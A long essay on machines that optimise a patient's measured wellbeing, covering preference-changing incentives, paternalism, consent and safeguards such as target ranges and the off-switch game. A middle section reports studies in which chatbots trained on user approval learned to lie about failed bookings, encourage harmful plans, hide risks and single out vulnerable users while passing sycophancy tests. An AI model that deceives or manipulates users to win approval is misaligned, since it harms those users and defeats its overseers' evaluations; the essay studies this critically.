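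A machine that maximises a patient's moment-to-moment wellbeing has what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time objective, because each score in W₁ + W₂ + … + W_T comes from the patient's brain as it is at that moment. They also put several existing methods in this class, including some that learn from people's reactions as they watch a machine, although those people are usually judging what the machine does to something other than themselves.

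A hedonist might say that if Ruth really is happier for 29 sessions, the machine has done well. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can put the feelings of different "selves" on one scale and add them up. They also give an example, adapted here to a patient, in which maximising the real-time objective goes against what every version of the person prefers. When her stimulator is off, she values being left alone at 5 and stimulation at 0. When it is on, everything feels better, and she values being left alone at 25 and stimulation at 20. She would rather be left alone in both conditions, yet the machine stimulates her at every step but the last, because that keeps her in the condition where all her ratings are higher.

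This is a strong objection for anyone who thinks wellbeing depends on getting what one wants. It won't persuade a committed hedonist, who can say that the patient feels better with the current on and is wrong to refuse it.

Bob might try to protect himself by exaggerating and valuing the first step at −10,000. But the influenced Bob could exaggerate too, and there is no obvious point where they would stop. A patient whose ratings come from a decoder couldn't exaggerate at all.

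### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, θ₀ and θ₁, no chance events and no way back once the machine has changed the person. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, in the very long run, if the machine starts from s and θ and follows the strategy π. Let s₀ be the starting state, s′ the state just after the influence, and π₀ any strategy that never influences the person. If some strategy π satisfies

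r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some positive number ε, then with a long enough horizon every strategy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person.

If the changed person would give even slightly higher scores in the long run than the original person ever could, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The proof works because influencing someone lowers the total score by a fixed amount, while the gain is at least ε per step and keeps adding up. Carroll and colleagues say an objective has an influence incentive if all its best strategies alter the course of a person's preferences. They count accidental changes too.

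The theorem doesn't show that a real machine would discover how to change its patient, or how long that would take. It might also seem to be a reason to use short horizons, because a machine that adds up scores over one afternoon can't raise its total with an influence that takes a month to affect the score, and has no time for one that needs many steps.

But a short horizon also leaves out harms that appear later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a click today but loses the reader's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. An exoskeleton that maximises only this afternoon's score will make Ruth's exercises easy, because the resulting weakness in her arm won't affect the score until later. Over six months, the weak arm might lower the score if it makes her unhappy. The machine could then raise the score by helping her recover, or by teaching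 her not to mind the weakness.

It can even be hard to tell how long a machine's horizon is. Suppose an exoskeleton picks today's setting by predicting the patient's average score for the month. If engineers keep retraining the prediction on data from the exoskeleton's earlier choices, the device can end up with the same strategy as a machine that plans the whole month, even though it seems to make one decision at a time.

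### Which Ruth should judge?

If no horizon is safe, designers might change whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ruth as she is at each session | The machine gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | Ruth as she is at the end, judging every session | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
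| Initial | Ruth as she was at the start | She can't change her mind |
| Natural-shift | Ruth as she would have become without the machine | It won't help her to want anything better than she would have wanted anyway |
| Constrained | Ruth as she is at each session, but the machine must leave the course of her preferences unchanged | The machine may be allowed to do almost nothing |
| Short-sighted | Ruth as she is now, judging only the next step | It ignores the weak arm she will have later |
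| Privileged | One chosen version of Ruth, such as Ruth when fully informed | Somebody has to choose the version |
| No worse than inaction | Every version of Ruth she could become | One version can veto almost anything |

The final objective is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but it rewards influence even more. In Bob's case, influence raises the score after a single step, because the score uses only the opinion he holds once he already believes the conspiracy theories.

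Scoring treatment by the patient's initial preferences can trap people, although it seems to remove the incentive to change those preferences. If a severely depressed patient begins treatment wanting only to be left alone, the machine will score the whole treatment by that wish. Asking her again later helps only if she is still free to answer differently. If the machine has already influenced her, she may simply confirm her new preferences, and engineers who then recalibrated the decoder would build those preferences into it.

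The initial objective can also push people away from the preferences it optimises for. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant motivates him to become one. He then finds that he hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. The natural-shift, short-sighted and privileged objectives can produce the same result.

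The last objective in the table is the most cautious one that still allows influence. Let EU_θ(π) be the total value of the strategy π as judged by the person in cognitive state θ. The machine may follow π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach.

Among the strategies that pass, the AI must choose one for which there is no alternative that every version of the person would prefer. This can work well, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may encourage either one. In Bob's case, though, only inaction passes.

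It is also unclear what inaction means for patients. If Ruth's exoskeleton did nothing, she might have an ordinary physiotherapy session or no session at all. For someone who already has a stimulator, inaction could mean switching it off or leaving the current unchanged. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is difficult to define in practice, but they remain cautiously optimistic about machines because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

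### Chatbots that learned from approval

Bob, Derek and their numbers are invented, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a real learning system would discover harmful ways to win approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated this until its ratings stopped improving. The conversations covered four kinds of situation, with 28 variants and about 128,000 openings.

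The chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these situations before training. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

| Situation | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A booking fails where the user can't see it | Hearing that all is well | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
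| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The experience of having tried it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |

The smoking case comes closest to the theory, because the chatbot gets better ratings by changing what the user does next. But the researchers wrote the simulation so that users who smoked enjoyed it and then gave better ratings, a set-up they call unrealistic.

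The assumption that every user would reward bad advice is also unrealistic, so the researchers ran the first situation again with only 2% of users who would. The chatbot learned to identify these users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, found no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some situations, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

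When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning in private, it nearly always justified its harmful answers as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

These results are good evidence that training on approval can teach a machine to exploit people's weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that it can teach a machine to reshape what people want. The users were simulated, and most conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful.

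Some evidence comes from real people. Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed, but it had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings mattered. Neither case shows that users came to want different things. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

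A wellbeing machine fitted to a single patient could exploit that patient's weaknesses even more easily. Williams and colleagues expect models tailored to individual users to make the problem worse.

### Rewards from brain signals

None of the experiments with brain-signal rewards described so far reports a machine that exploited the signal or changed its user's preferences, but most could not have shown this. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), for example, the machine learned from decoders fitted to an EEG dataset, so it had no live user whose preferences it could have changed.

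Experiments with live participants, such as the cursor and virtual-reality studies, have been too short and simple for a machine to learn to reshape someone's hopes. So the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that a device adapting to one patient for months wouldn't learn to do this.

Some newer methods may also give a machine more to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* criticises earlier systems for wasting information by treating an error response as a yes-or-no trigger. A graded reward uses more of the signal, but it can also let the machine gain a little from every change in the decoder's output, whatever caused it. With a yes-or-no trigger, the machine gains nothing by pushing the reading further once it is below the threshold.

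### Therapy is supposed to change people

Doctors and therapists could object that influence isn't always sinister, since changing people is often the point of treatment. A patient with depression hopes to start wanting things again. Carroll and colleagues agree, and they describe a therapy chatbot that does harm by adhering too closely to its user's initial preferences. The user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot first learns his preferences, so it keeps encouraging them. Without the chatbot, he might have come to question them.

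They also show why a formula can't easily separate good influence from bad. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI trainer can leave her alone, which she values at +10, or nudge her to exercise, which she values at −100 while she is tired. Once she has started moving, she values each nudge at +100. Bob's case has the same numbers, so a rule that uses only the numbers can't approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy theories, as many people would.

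L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Diana's trainer passes this test, but so do Bob's conspiracy theories, because Bob is delighted with them. Richard Pettigrew therefore proposes that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it, which rules out what happened to Bob. This seems to rule out Diana's trainer too, but Pettigrew distinguishes what someone values at the moment from an overall view that gives some weight to their past and future selves. A tired Diana may hate the nudge and still think, overall, that the trainer should go ahead.

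Pettigrew's test works well for Ruth. If she asks at the start for an exoskeleton that pushes her, and is glad of it at the end, her complaints during the eleventh repetition don't make the pushing illegitimate. She probably wouldn't have agreed to a machine that would teach her to stop caring about her arm. But the test depends on asking her in advance about the change that happens, and a learning machine may find changes nobody thought to ask about.

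Another approach is to look at how the change comes about. A therapist can tell Ruth why the exercise matters, and she can check the reasons and reject them. If a machine learns that she complains less when it hides her progress chart, and so hides it, she has no reasons to check. If the system misled Bob, this difference explains what is wrong in his case better than the numbers do. But accepting only changes that come from reasons would be too strict, because antidepressants and electrical stimulation don't work by persuasion, and patients ask for both.

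The purpose of an influence matters too. A good therapist encourages a patient to accept a loss because it is permanent. A machine that maximises the score would encourage acceptance whenever that was the easiest way to raise the score, even if the arm could still recover. The patient might hear the same words in both cases and be grateful for them afterwards.

Some of the patients who most need to change are the least likely to approve of the change beforehand. Someone with severe depression may refuse treatment because she is sure that nothing will help, yet thank her doctors three months later if she is treated anyway. If her overall view is as hopeless as her mood, she would go untreated under Pettigrew's test.

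## When does improving a patient's mood become paternalism?

If doctors treat a severely depressed patient against her will, they have overruled her, even if she thanks them later. Many people would call this paternalism and also think the doctors were right.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests three conditions. Somebody, X, acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z if:

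1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Acting without consent is broader than acting against someone's will, because a person who doesn't know what is happening neither consents nor refuses. A stimulator whose bursts are too weak to feel could therefore meet the second condition even if the patient never objects.

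Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to define. For example, it is unclear whether a wife limits her husband's liberty if she hides her sleeping pills because he may be suicidal. Brain stimulation is an even harder case, because it can change which options a patient wants while leaving all of them open.

### Kinds of paternalism

Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure that someone is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

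A doctor can interfere with a patient's means or with her ends. Suppose a patient asks for more current because she wrongly believes it will help her sleep. If the doctor refuses because it won't help, the doctor is correcting a mistake about means. Refusing because the doctor thinks she cares too much about feeling good rejects one of her ends, which is much harder to defend.

Paternalism can be open or covert. A health warning on a cigarette packet is open, since smokers can see the message and its purpose. Covert influence can also work. When researchers hung a picture of eyes above an office coffee machine, workers paid for their coffee more often, though most hadn't noticed the picture or connected it with paying. But influence may not depend on secrecy. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, default options influenced people just as much when they knew that researchers had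 chosen the defaults for their effect.

A patient can consent to covert treatment in advance. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* mentions an author, Singh, who would willingly sign an advance directive allowing doctors to medicate him secretly if he ever needed it.

### Mill's two arguments

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He applied this principle to adults of ordinary understanding, not to children.

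In an earlier essay also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments behind this principle. The utilitarian one is that adults usually know their own lives best and care most about how they go, so outsiders who interfere tend to do more harm than good. Dworkin points out that this supports only a presumption against interference. The argument would not apply to exceptions that someone could reliably identify, and a good enough mood decoder might identify some of them.

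Mill's other argument is that choosing is valuable in itself. He thought a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if another would be better. More accurate predictions don't weaken this argument. But it can justify some paternalism, because people can use their freedom to give it up. Mill wouldn't allow anyone to sell himself into slavery. Someone who shared his reasoning might also refuse to implant a device that would leave its user unable to want it removed.

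### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein think mild paternalism can respect people's choices. A nudge, in their sense, changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or significantly changing the incentives. Their examples include automatic enrolment in a pension plan that employees can leave. They want nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

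Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which picks the route after the driver has picked the destination. The comparison fits Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medicines but forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. It also fits Ted, who has long wanted to stop smoking and does so because he can't bear the pictures on cigarette packets.

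Thomas's case is harder. He has a serious illness and can't decide whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. He is equally content in both cases and approves of either nudge, so the doctor can't use his approval to choose between them.

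Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, argues that even Thomas's contentment may not last. On the way to the operating theatre, Thomas might read a website that presents the risks the other way round, and wish he had refused. Anyone applying Sunstein's test would then have to choose between two of Thomas's judgements. Sugden thinks they could do so only by assuming that an inner rational agent in Thomas already knows what he wants.

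Sunstein accepts that in such cases someone has to ask directly what would be good for Thomas. The test still excludes nudges that people dislike afterwards. But Sunstein is uncomfortable that a nudge could pass it by changing what people want, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

Like Bob's conspiracy theories, a current that makes a patient content with whatever current she receives would pass the test, at any voltage.

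Writers also disagree about whether nudging is paternalism at all. Dworkin says a warning label doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and that "benevolence" would describe most nudges just as well. Sugden similarly objects, in discussing the navigation device, that "paternalism" no longer means much if it covers hiring any expert help. On this stricter view, a machine that shows a patient her mood chart and suggests a walk is only giving advice.

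### Four ways to set the target

Imagine that Irene has a stimulator for depression. It estimates her mood from her brain activity and adjusts the current to keep the estimate near a target. Whether this is paternalism depends largely on who chooses the target:

| Design | Interference | Consent | Reason | Paternalism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irene sets the target and can switch the device off | None she hasn't chosen | Yes, and she can withdraw it | Her own wish | No |
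| Her clinician sets the target | When the clinician overrules a request | To the treatment, though perhaps not to the level | Her good, often along with cost, risk and professional duty | Sometimes, and openly |
| The machine infers the target from her brain responses | When it changes her moods or wishes in ways she didn't choose | Only as far as she agreed to let the machine choose | Her good, as its designers understand it | It can be, and she may not notice |
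| The machine overrides her stated wish because the score predicts regret | Yes | No, unless she agreed beforehand | Her good | Yes, and hard paternalism if she has capacity |

Letting Irene set her own target would avoid paternalism, but the result could still be bad. The woman with the thalamic electrode controlled her own dial, and she neglected her family and her health.

Rainey and Erden (2020), in *Correcting the Brain?*, raise the problem that a closed-loop device may affect whether its user ever reconsiders using it, because it keeps her in a state that somebody chose when they first calibrated it. A driver who regrets setting out can turn the car round, but the device could leave Irene unable to want to switch it off, and then an off switch would not protect her.

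Clinicians already refuse some requests for a happier setting. Damiaan Denys told the young woman with OCD that making her happy wasn't the job. The psychiatrist Andrew Krystal draws a similar distinction in *A brain implant that zaps away negative thoughts raises thorny ethical questions* (Karlis, 2021), saying that the team's goal for the patient Scangos and colleagues treated was to eliminate her depression, not to make her happy.

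By Dworkin's third condition, a doctor who refuses a request because it falls outside medicine isn't being paternalistic, since the refusal doesn't rest on a belief about the patient's good. Dworkin himself wonders whether the word "only" makes the condition too strict. This result seems too lenient on the doctor in Denys's case, because the woman lost a setting she wanted and couldn't get it from anyone else. She did at least know who had refused her and why, and could argue.

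### How a target can drift

Irene's device could change from one design to another without anybody intending it. In this invented example, it happens in five steps:

1. Irene rates her mood every evening and chooses a target of 6 out of 10. The device adjusts the current to keep her there.
2. She finds the ratings a chore, so her doctor suggests that the decoder fill in the evenings she skips. She agrees.
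3. She feels well and stops rating altogether. Every "6" now comes from the decoder.
4. A software update lets the device adjust the target itself when her brain responses suggest dissatisfaction. The manufacturer describes this as better personalisation, and the clinic installs it.
5. Her responses show the least dissatisfaction when the decoder puts her mood at 8, so the device settles there.

Irene agreed to the first two steps. At the third step the device still has the target she chose, but nobody is checking whether she would still rate her mood 6 when the device scores it 6. She loses control of the target at the fourth step, because the device now sets the target itself, and she had agreed only to let it adjust how it reached the mood she chose.

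Broad consent to future updates, which the manufacturer might say she gave when she agreed to the implant, isn't enough. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the example of a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, notices spots that might indicate a disease that isn't life-threatening, and performs a second procedure without waking the patient to ask. The patient's consent to the first procedure didn't cover the second. If consent to an adaptive device covered everything it might learn to do, the device would have a "carte blanche" that medical ethics doesn't give to surgeons.

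Nobody decided that Irene should live at 8. It happened because the engineers added a feature, the clinic installed an update, and she skipped a chore. She still has her off switch, but she has little reason to use it when she feels that well.

Patients can also hand over this decision knowingly. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016) cites interviews in which people with epilepsy cared about whether a device would disrupt their daily routines. Kellmeyer and colleagues infer that some would rather let the device act alone than live with constant warnings. If Irene agreed to let the machine look for a better target within limits she understood, it wouldn't be paternalism for the machine to do so.

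### Overriding a wish to prevent regret

Suppose Irene is finishing a book of poems and asks for less current for two weeks because she wants to feel things more sharply. The device predicts that she will regret this and leaves the current unchanged.

The prediction that Irene will regret her choice may be right, since she may have forgotten how bad last winter was. But regret wouldn't show that the choice was a mistake, because she might have two bad weeks and also write her best poem. If Mill's second argument is sound, the choice is hers even if it is a mistake.

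The prediction would also be hard to correct. Say Irene makes 100 requests in a year and the device refuses 40. The engineers can check its predictions for the 60 requests it grants, but nobody learns how many of the other 40 she would have been happy with. If the device then lifts her mood, she may be glad it refused her, and the engineers could easily count that as a success.

A soft paternalist would instead program the device to tell Irene that her mood fell sharply the last time she reduced the current, ask whether she still wants to go ahead, and then do as she says. This treats her like the man on the bridge, who may not know it is damaged.

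### Can a device be a paternalist?

A doctor who overrules Irene believes that doing so is good for her. It is doubtful that a stimulator can have such a belief, so it is unclear whether one can be paternalistic.

Tesink and colleagues ask whether a closed-loop device can infringe its user's rights over her own mind. Normally, only a moral agent can infringe someone's rights. Some philosophers think moral agency requires consciousness. Others, such as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, think it is enough that a system runs without outside control, interacts with its surroundings, adapts, and does things with moral consequences. Tesink and colleagues assume a minimal view of this second kind, but they don't think being a moral agent in this sense makes a device blameworthy.

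They then describe patient X, an imaginary woman with a self-learning stimulator for depression. She agreed to a treatment that would act on the same part of her brain chemistry as the antidepressants she had taken. After several months, the device detects a depressive episode coming on and stimulates her reward system instead. The episode doesn't happen, but she becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Whether the device has infringed her rights depends on how many agents are present:

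- If she and the device are two agents, it has interfered with her mind as another person might.
- If the device has become part of her, there is nobody else to infringe her rights. The euphoria is then like a memory that comes to mind unbidden.
- If they are a hybrid, sometimes acting together and sometimes apart, the answer depends on which they were doing at the time, and this may be hard to tell.

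The one-agent view oddly implies that the more deeply a device shapes what a patient thinks and wants, the less it can wrong her. Tesink and colleagues recognise that this could leave her with too little protection. But the company that built the device is still a separate party that can wrong her, however closely the device has merged with her.

Tesink and colleagues doubt that designers or doctors are the ones who infringe patient X's rights, because neither controls what a self-learning device does from moment to moment. Yet people can set a system's limits without controlling each of its actions. Somebody allowed patient X's device to stimulate her reward system, or failed to prevent it. Kellmeyer and colleagues are more willing to call a complex learning device a moral agent, but they also note the argument that engineers stay accountable because they decide how much freedom to give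 the device.

The minimal view of agency doesn't settle whether a device can be paternalistic, because paternalism depends on motive as well as on what happens. Only the people who chose the score, not the stimulator that raises it, have a view about whether a high score is good for Irene. If they also wrote a rule letting predicted regret outweigh her stated wish, they are the ones being paternalistic, and the device is carrying out their rule.

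In Patient X's case, by contrast, her doctor and the manufacturer failed to keep the treatment within her consent. This was wrong but not paternalistic, because neither of them thought that euphoria would be good for her. With learning machines, this kind of wrong may be more likely than paternalism.

Rainey and Erden borrow the term "technological paternalism" for the risk that clinicians will trust a device's output over what a patient reports about herself. A doctor who tells Irene that she can't be unhappy because the decoder shows an 8 is making this mistake and is responsible for overruling her.

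### Less autonomy or more?

In *Staying in the Loop*, Sara Goering and colleagues propose a relational view of autonomy. On this view, a stimulator need not threaten its user's autonomy and can support it by helping the user carry out their intentions. *Deep Brain Stimulation and Relational Agency* discusses a related proposal by Timothy Brown, who regards stimulators as less than full partners but "more than mere props".

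Wajnerman-Paz (2024), in *Identifying Relational Applications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment Resistant Depression*, accepts that autonomy can depend on outside help but argues that only some stimulators provide it. To be autonomous, a person has to regulate her own motivation to some degree. Wajnerman-Paz thinks that stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, as Scangos and colleagues did, helps her do this, but that stimulating the subgenual cingulate, roughly the area Alagapan and colleagues chose, changes her motivation directly and so regulates it for her.

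Researchers are still trying to find out how these two treatments work, so it is risky to base an ethical conclusion on their mechanisms. A patient who can plan her week again after cingulate stimulation may also have more control over her life, whatever happened in the circuit. But Wajnerman-Paz is right that influencing someone's motives doesn't always support their agency. A friend who puts something in your drink so that you'll want to go to an appointment isn't supporting your agency in the way they would by driving you there.

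Doctors who treat depression often reply that the illness damages autonomy far more than deep brain stimulation does. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, use Frankfurt's theory to explain why. A depressed patient may wholeheartedly want to get up, go to work and see friends, and still stay in bed. Her second-order desires are intact, but she can't act on them. Treatment that restores her energy lets her do what she already wanted. Some patients became more active, made new acquaintances or went back to part-time work even though their symptom scores hardly improved.

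This is a persuasive account of many depressed patients, though the evidence is indirect. Beeker and colleagues found no systematic studies of how stimulation affects autonomy, and most of their cases of disturbed behaviour involve patients with Parkinson's disease. (Schlaepfer and Coenen had both received funding from Medtronic, which makes stimulators.) Their argument doesn't remove the need for consent. Forcing treatment on someone is still paternalism, even if restoring her autonomy may be the best reason for it. A patient who has stopped wanting to recover also doesn't fit their description.

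The philosopher Laura Specker Sullivan told Karlis that stimulation for depression is best compared to ordinary antidepressants. It removes lethargy and low mood without making patients think particular thoughts, and people have long worried that pills could also make them feel unlike themselves. She added that stimulation may feel different because it can change a mood so quickly.

The comparison works well for a stimulator at a fixed setting but is weaker for a device that learns. A pill doesn't adjust its own dose or change its purpose. Someone who takes one every morning also has a daily chance to stop, while Irene's implant keeps running unless she intervenes.

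Critics of stimulation sometimes argue instead that a patient's wishes under the current aren't authentically hers. Pugh and colleagues warn that such appeals to authenticity can hide paternalism. Beeker and colleagues explain that this could happen because nobody can judge whether a decision is authentic until the patient has made it, so doctors may end up judging what she decided. They will find her choice authentic if they approve of it, and can blame the illness or the device if they don't. Doctors could respond this way to Irene's request for less current, or to a request for more.

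### Patients who can't decide

Doctors need not do whatever a patient says when she can't understand the decision, but depression alone seldom takes this ability away. In a study that Beeker and colleagues cite, only 5.4% of depressed inpatients had impaired understanding of a treatment decision and 7.6% had impaired reasoning about it. Like other trial volunteers, depressed people considering stimulation trials tend to overrate the benefits and underrate the risks.

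However, tests of understanding can miss other problems. A 49-year-old woman with depression was asked to consent to electroconvulsive therapy. When she heard that about one patient in 3,000 dies from complications, she said she hoped to be the one. She understood the risk, but Beeker and colleagues argue that her consent was invalid because consent exists to protect patients and she was using it to try to die.

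When a patient can't decide, someone else must decide for them, and there are two main standards for this. Substituted judgement means choosing what the patient would have chosen, given their values. The best-interests standard means choosing what would be best for them, usually giving some weight to what they used to want.

Suppose a man has been unresponsive since a brain injury, and a decoder has indicated distress for three weeks. Sedation would probably ease the distress but make him less likely to respond to his family. The decoder is of little use for substituted judgement, because it shows at most how he feels, not what he would give up to feel better. His sister's memory of him refusing strong painkillers so that he could stay alert for visitors would be much better evidence.

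Distress directly affects his best interests, so a trustworthy reading of it should count. Suppose the decoder detects 80% of real distress and gives a false alarm in 20% of patients who feel fine. A positive reading is then four times as likely if he is in distress than if he isn't. If his doctors had put the chance of distress at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, the reading raises the odds to 12 to 7, or about 63%. That is a good reason to look for a pressure sore or try a mild painkiller, but it isn't enough to justify heavy sedation, let alone a decision to let him die. Nobody knows these error rates for a patient who has never been able to confirm a reading, so even 63% would be a guess.

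Still, a weak signal may be more accurate than other people's guesses. Most people with locked-in syndrome who answered the survey on happiness rated themselves as happy, but relatives who imagine themselves in that position could easily assume they are unhappy.

A deliberate answer should count for more than either. Kellmeyer and colleagues say that minimally conscious patients may be able to assent or dissent even if they can't start a conversation or fully explain themselves. If doctors have tested the communication channel with questions about known facts, a repeated "no" is a reason to stop an optional treatment, even though it falls short of an informed refusal. An error response to the treatment isn't such a "no", because it could just mean that the patient was startled.

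### Binding a later self

Irene could try to settle such matters in advance with a Ulysses contract, in which a patient asks doctors to treat her later even if she objects at the time. The name comes from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If her earlier consent counts, overruling her later objection is not paternalism.

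*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed comments from 565 people with bipolar disorder, about a third of whom had been detained for treatment. Of the 565, 82% supported self-binding directives, mostly because they thought their judgement was distorted when they were ill. "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," one wrote. Another 12% rejected the directives, and 40% of this group said that their thinking was still valid during an episode.

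The true level of support is uncertain because only about 6% of those who received the questionnaire completed it, and the question began with the remark that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Sugden criticises similar wording in a survey by Sunstein, in which 70% of about 200 people said they had some problem with self-control. Sugden would rather count how many people use methods of restricting their own choices. He gives the example of a British betting firm where about 3,000 of 2.7 million customers locked themselves out of their accounts each week.

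Opponents of involuntary treatment object to Ulysses contracts altogether. The UN committee on the rights of disabled people rejects the notion of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises the narrower objection that the contracts usually take effect when the patient is probably still legally competent. They have to take effect this early because they are meant to let doctors act before an episode becomes severe. But the doctors are then following the patient's earlier decision over a current one that is probably also competent.

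A good reason to do this for bipolar disorder is that the episode will end, and the person who signed can then say whether the doctors did the right thing. A contract could work the same way for Irene if she asked her doctors to turn the current down whenever it made her manic, even if she begged for more.

It is much harder to justify a contract that keeps the device running when she is calm, competent and wants it off for good. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) discuss the reverse case, in which people agree before surgery to have an implant removed when a trial ends. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent can be valid when it is given, but argue that it shouldn't be decisive years later if the person has come to depend on the device and experiences it as part of herself, as Rita Leggett did. Nobody can know beforehand what living with an implant will be like. If that is a reason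 to ask the patient again before removing it, the same reason applies before refusing to remove it.

A contract also needs someone to decide when it applies. If Irene's mood score triggers it, the same device both changes her mood and determines whether her objections count. The contract needs an end point too. Odysseus's crew could untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, but the Dutch patient who chose the psychiatric ward had no such moment to wait for, because Parkinson's disease doesn't go away.

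## Which safeguards keep the patient in charge?

A Ulysses contract protects Irene only against problems she can foresee and describe. Designers can intervene earlier by changing what the machine tries to achieve and giving her ways to overrule it. Lawmakers and auditors can also restrict what the manufacturer builds.

### A range instead of a maximum

The simplest change is to stop maximising. Suppose Irene and her doctor agree that her mood score, W, should stay between a = 5 and b = 7 out of 10. The machine's reward at each moment is then

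r = −max(0, a − W, W − b).

The reward is 0 inside the range and negative outside it. A score of 6 gives a reward of 0, a score of 8 gives −1 and a score of 3 gives −2. The machine therefore gets no extra reward for moving Irene from 6 to 7, and it gets less if it settles at 8, as her device did after the software update.

A target range for frustration would also have stopped the exoskeleton from taking over the whole lift. In those invented figures, the patient gained the most strength at frustration scores of 4 and 6, so a range from 4 to 6 would have kept the help at a useful level. But the designers could choose that range only if somebody had measured strength as well as frustration.

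A range doesn't correct errors in the decoder. If the decoder drifts until it reads two points too high, Irene can feel like a 4 while the device registers a 6 and doesn't adjust the current. The device would also treat grief like illness, unless Irene could pause it. Any method of getting back into the range earns the same reward, including one that teaches her to expect less of life.

Restricting what the machine can do can help when limits on the score fail. The device that Scangos and colleagues implanted could deliver no more than 300 bursts a day, whatever it detected. The cap applies even when the decoder is wrong, but it may also withhold treatment when the patient needs more.

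### A machine that has to find out

Another approach is to treat the brain signal as evidence rather than as reward. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the assistance game in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In this game, the machine's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and has to infer them from what the person does. An error response would be one clue to what Irene wants, alongside her words and choices. If the machine made an electrode slip, the higher reading would not be evidence of her preferences, so the machine would have no incentive to cause the slip.

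This uncertainty can also give the machine a reason to let people overrule it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an increase in current is worth u to Irene. Increasing the current without asking is worth E[u] on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the machine asks and Irene always answers correctly, the current increases only when u is positive, so asking is worth E[max(u, 0)] on average, which is never less than either alternative.

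Suppose the increase is worth +10 if it is good for her and −10 if it is bad:

| | Machine 60% sure it is good | Machine 99% sure it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | 9.8 |
| Ask, and Irene always answers correctly | 6 | 9.9 |
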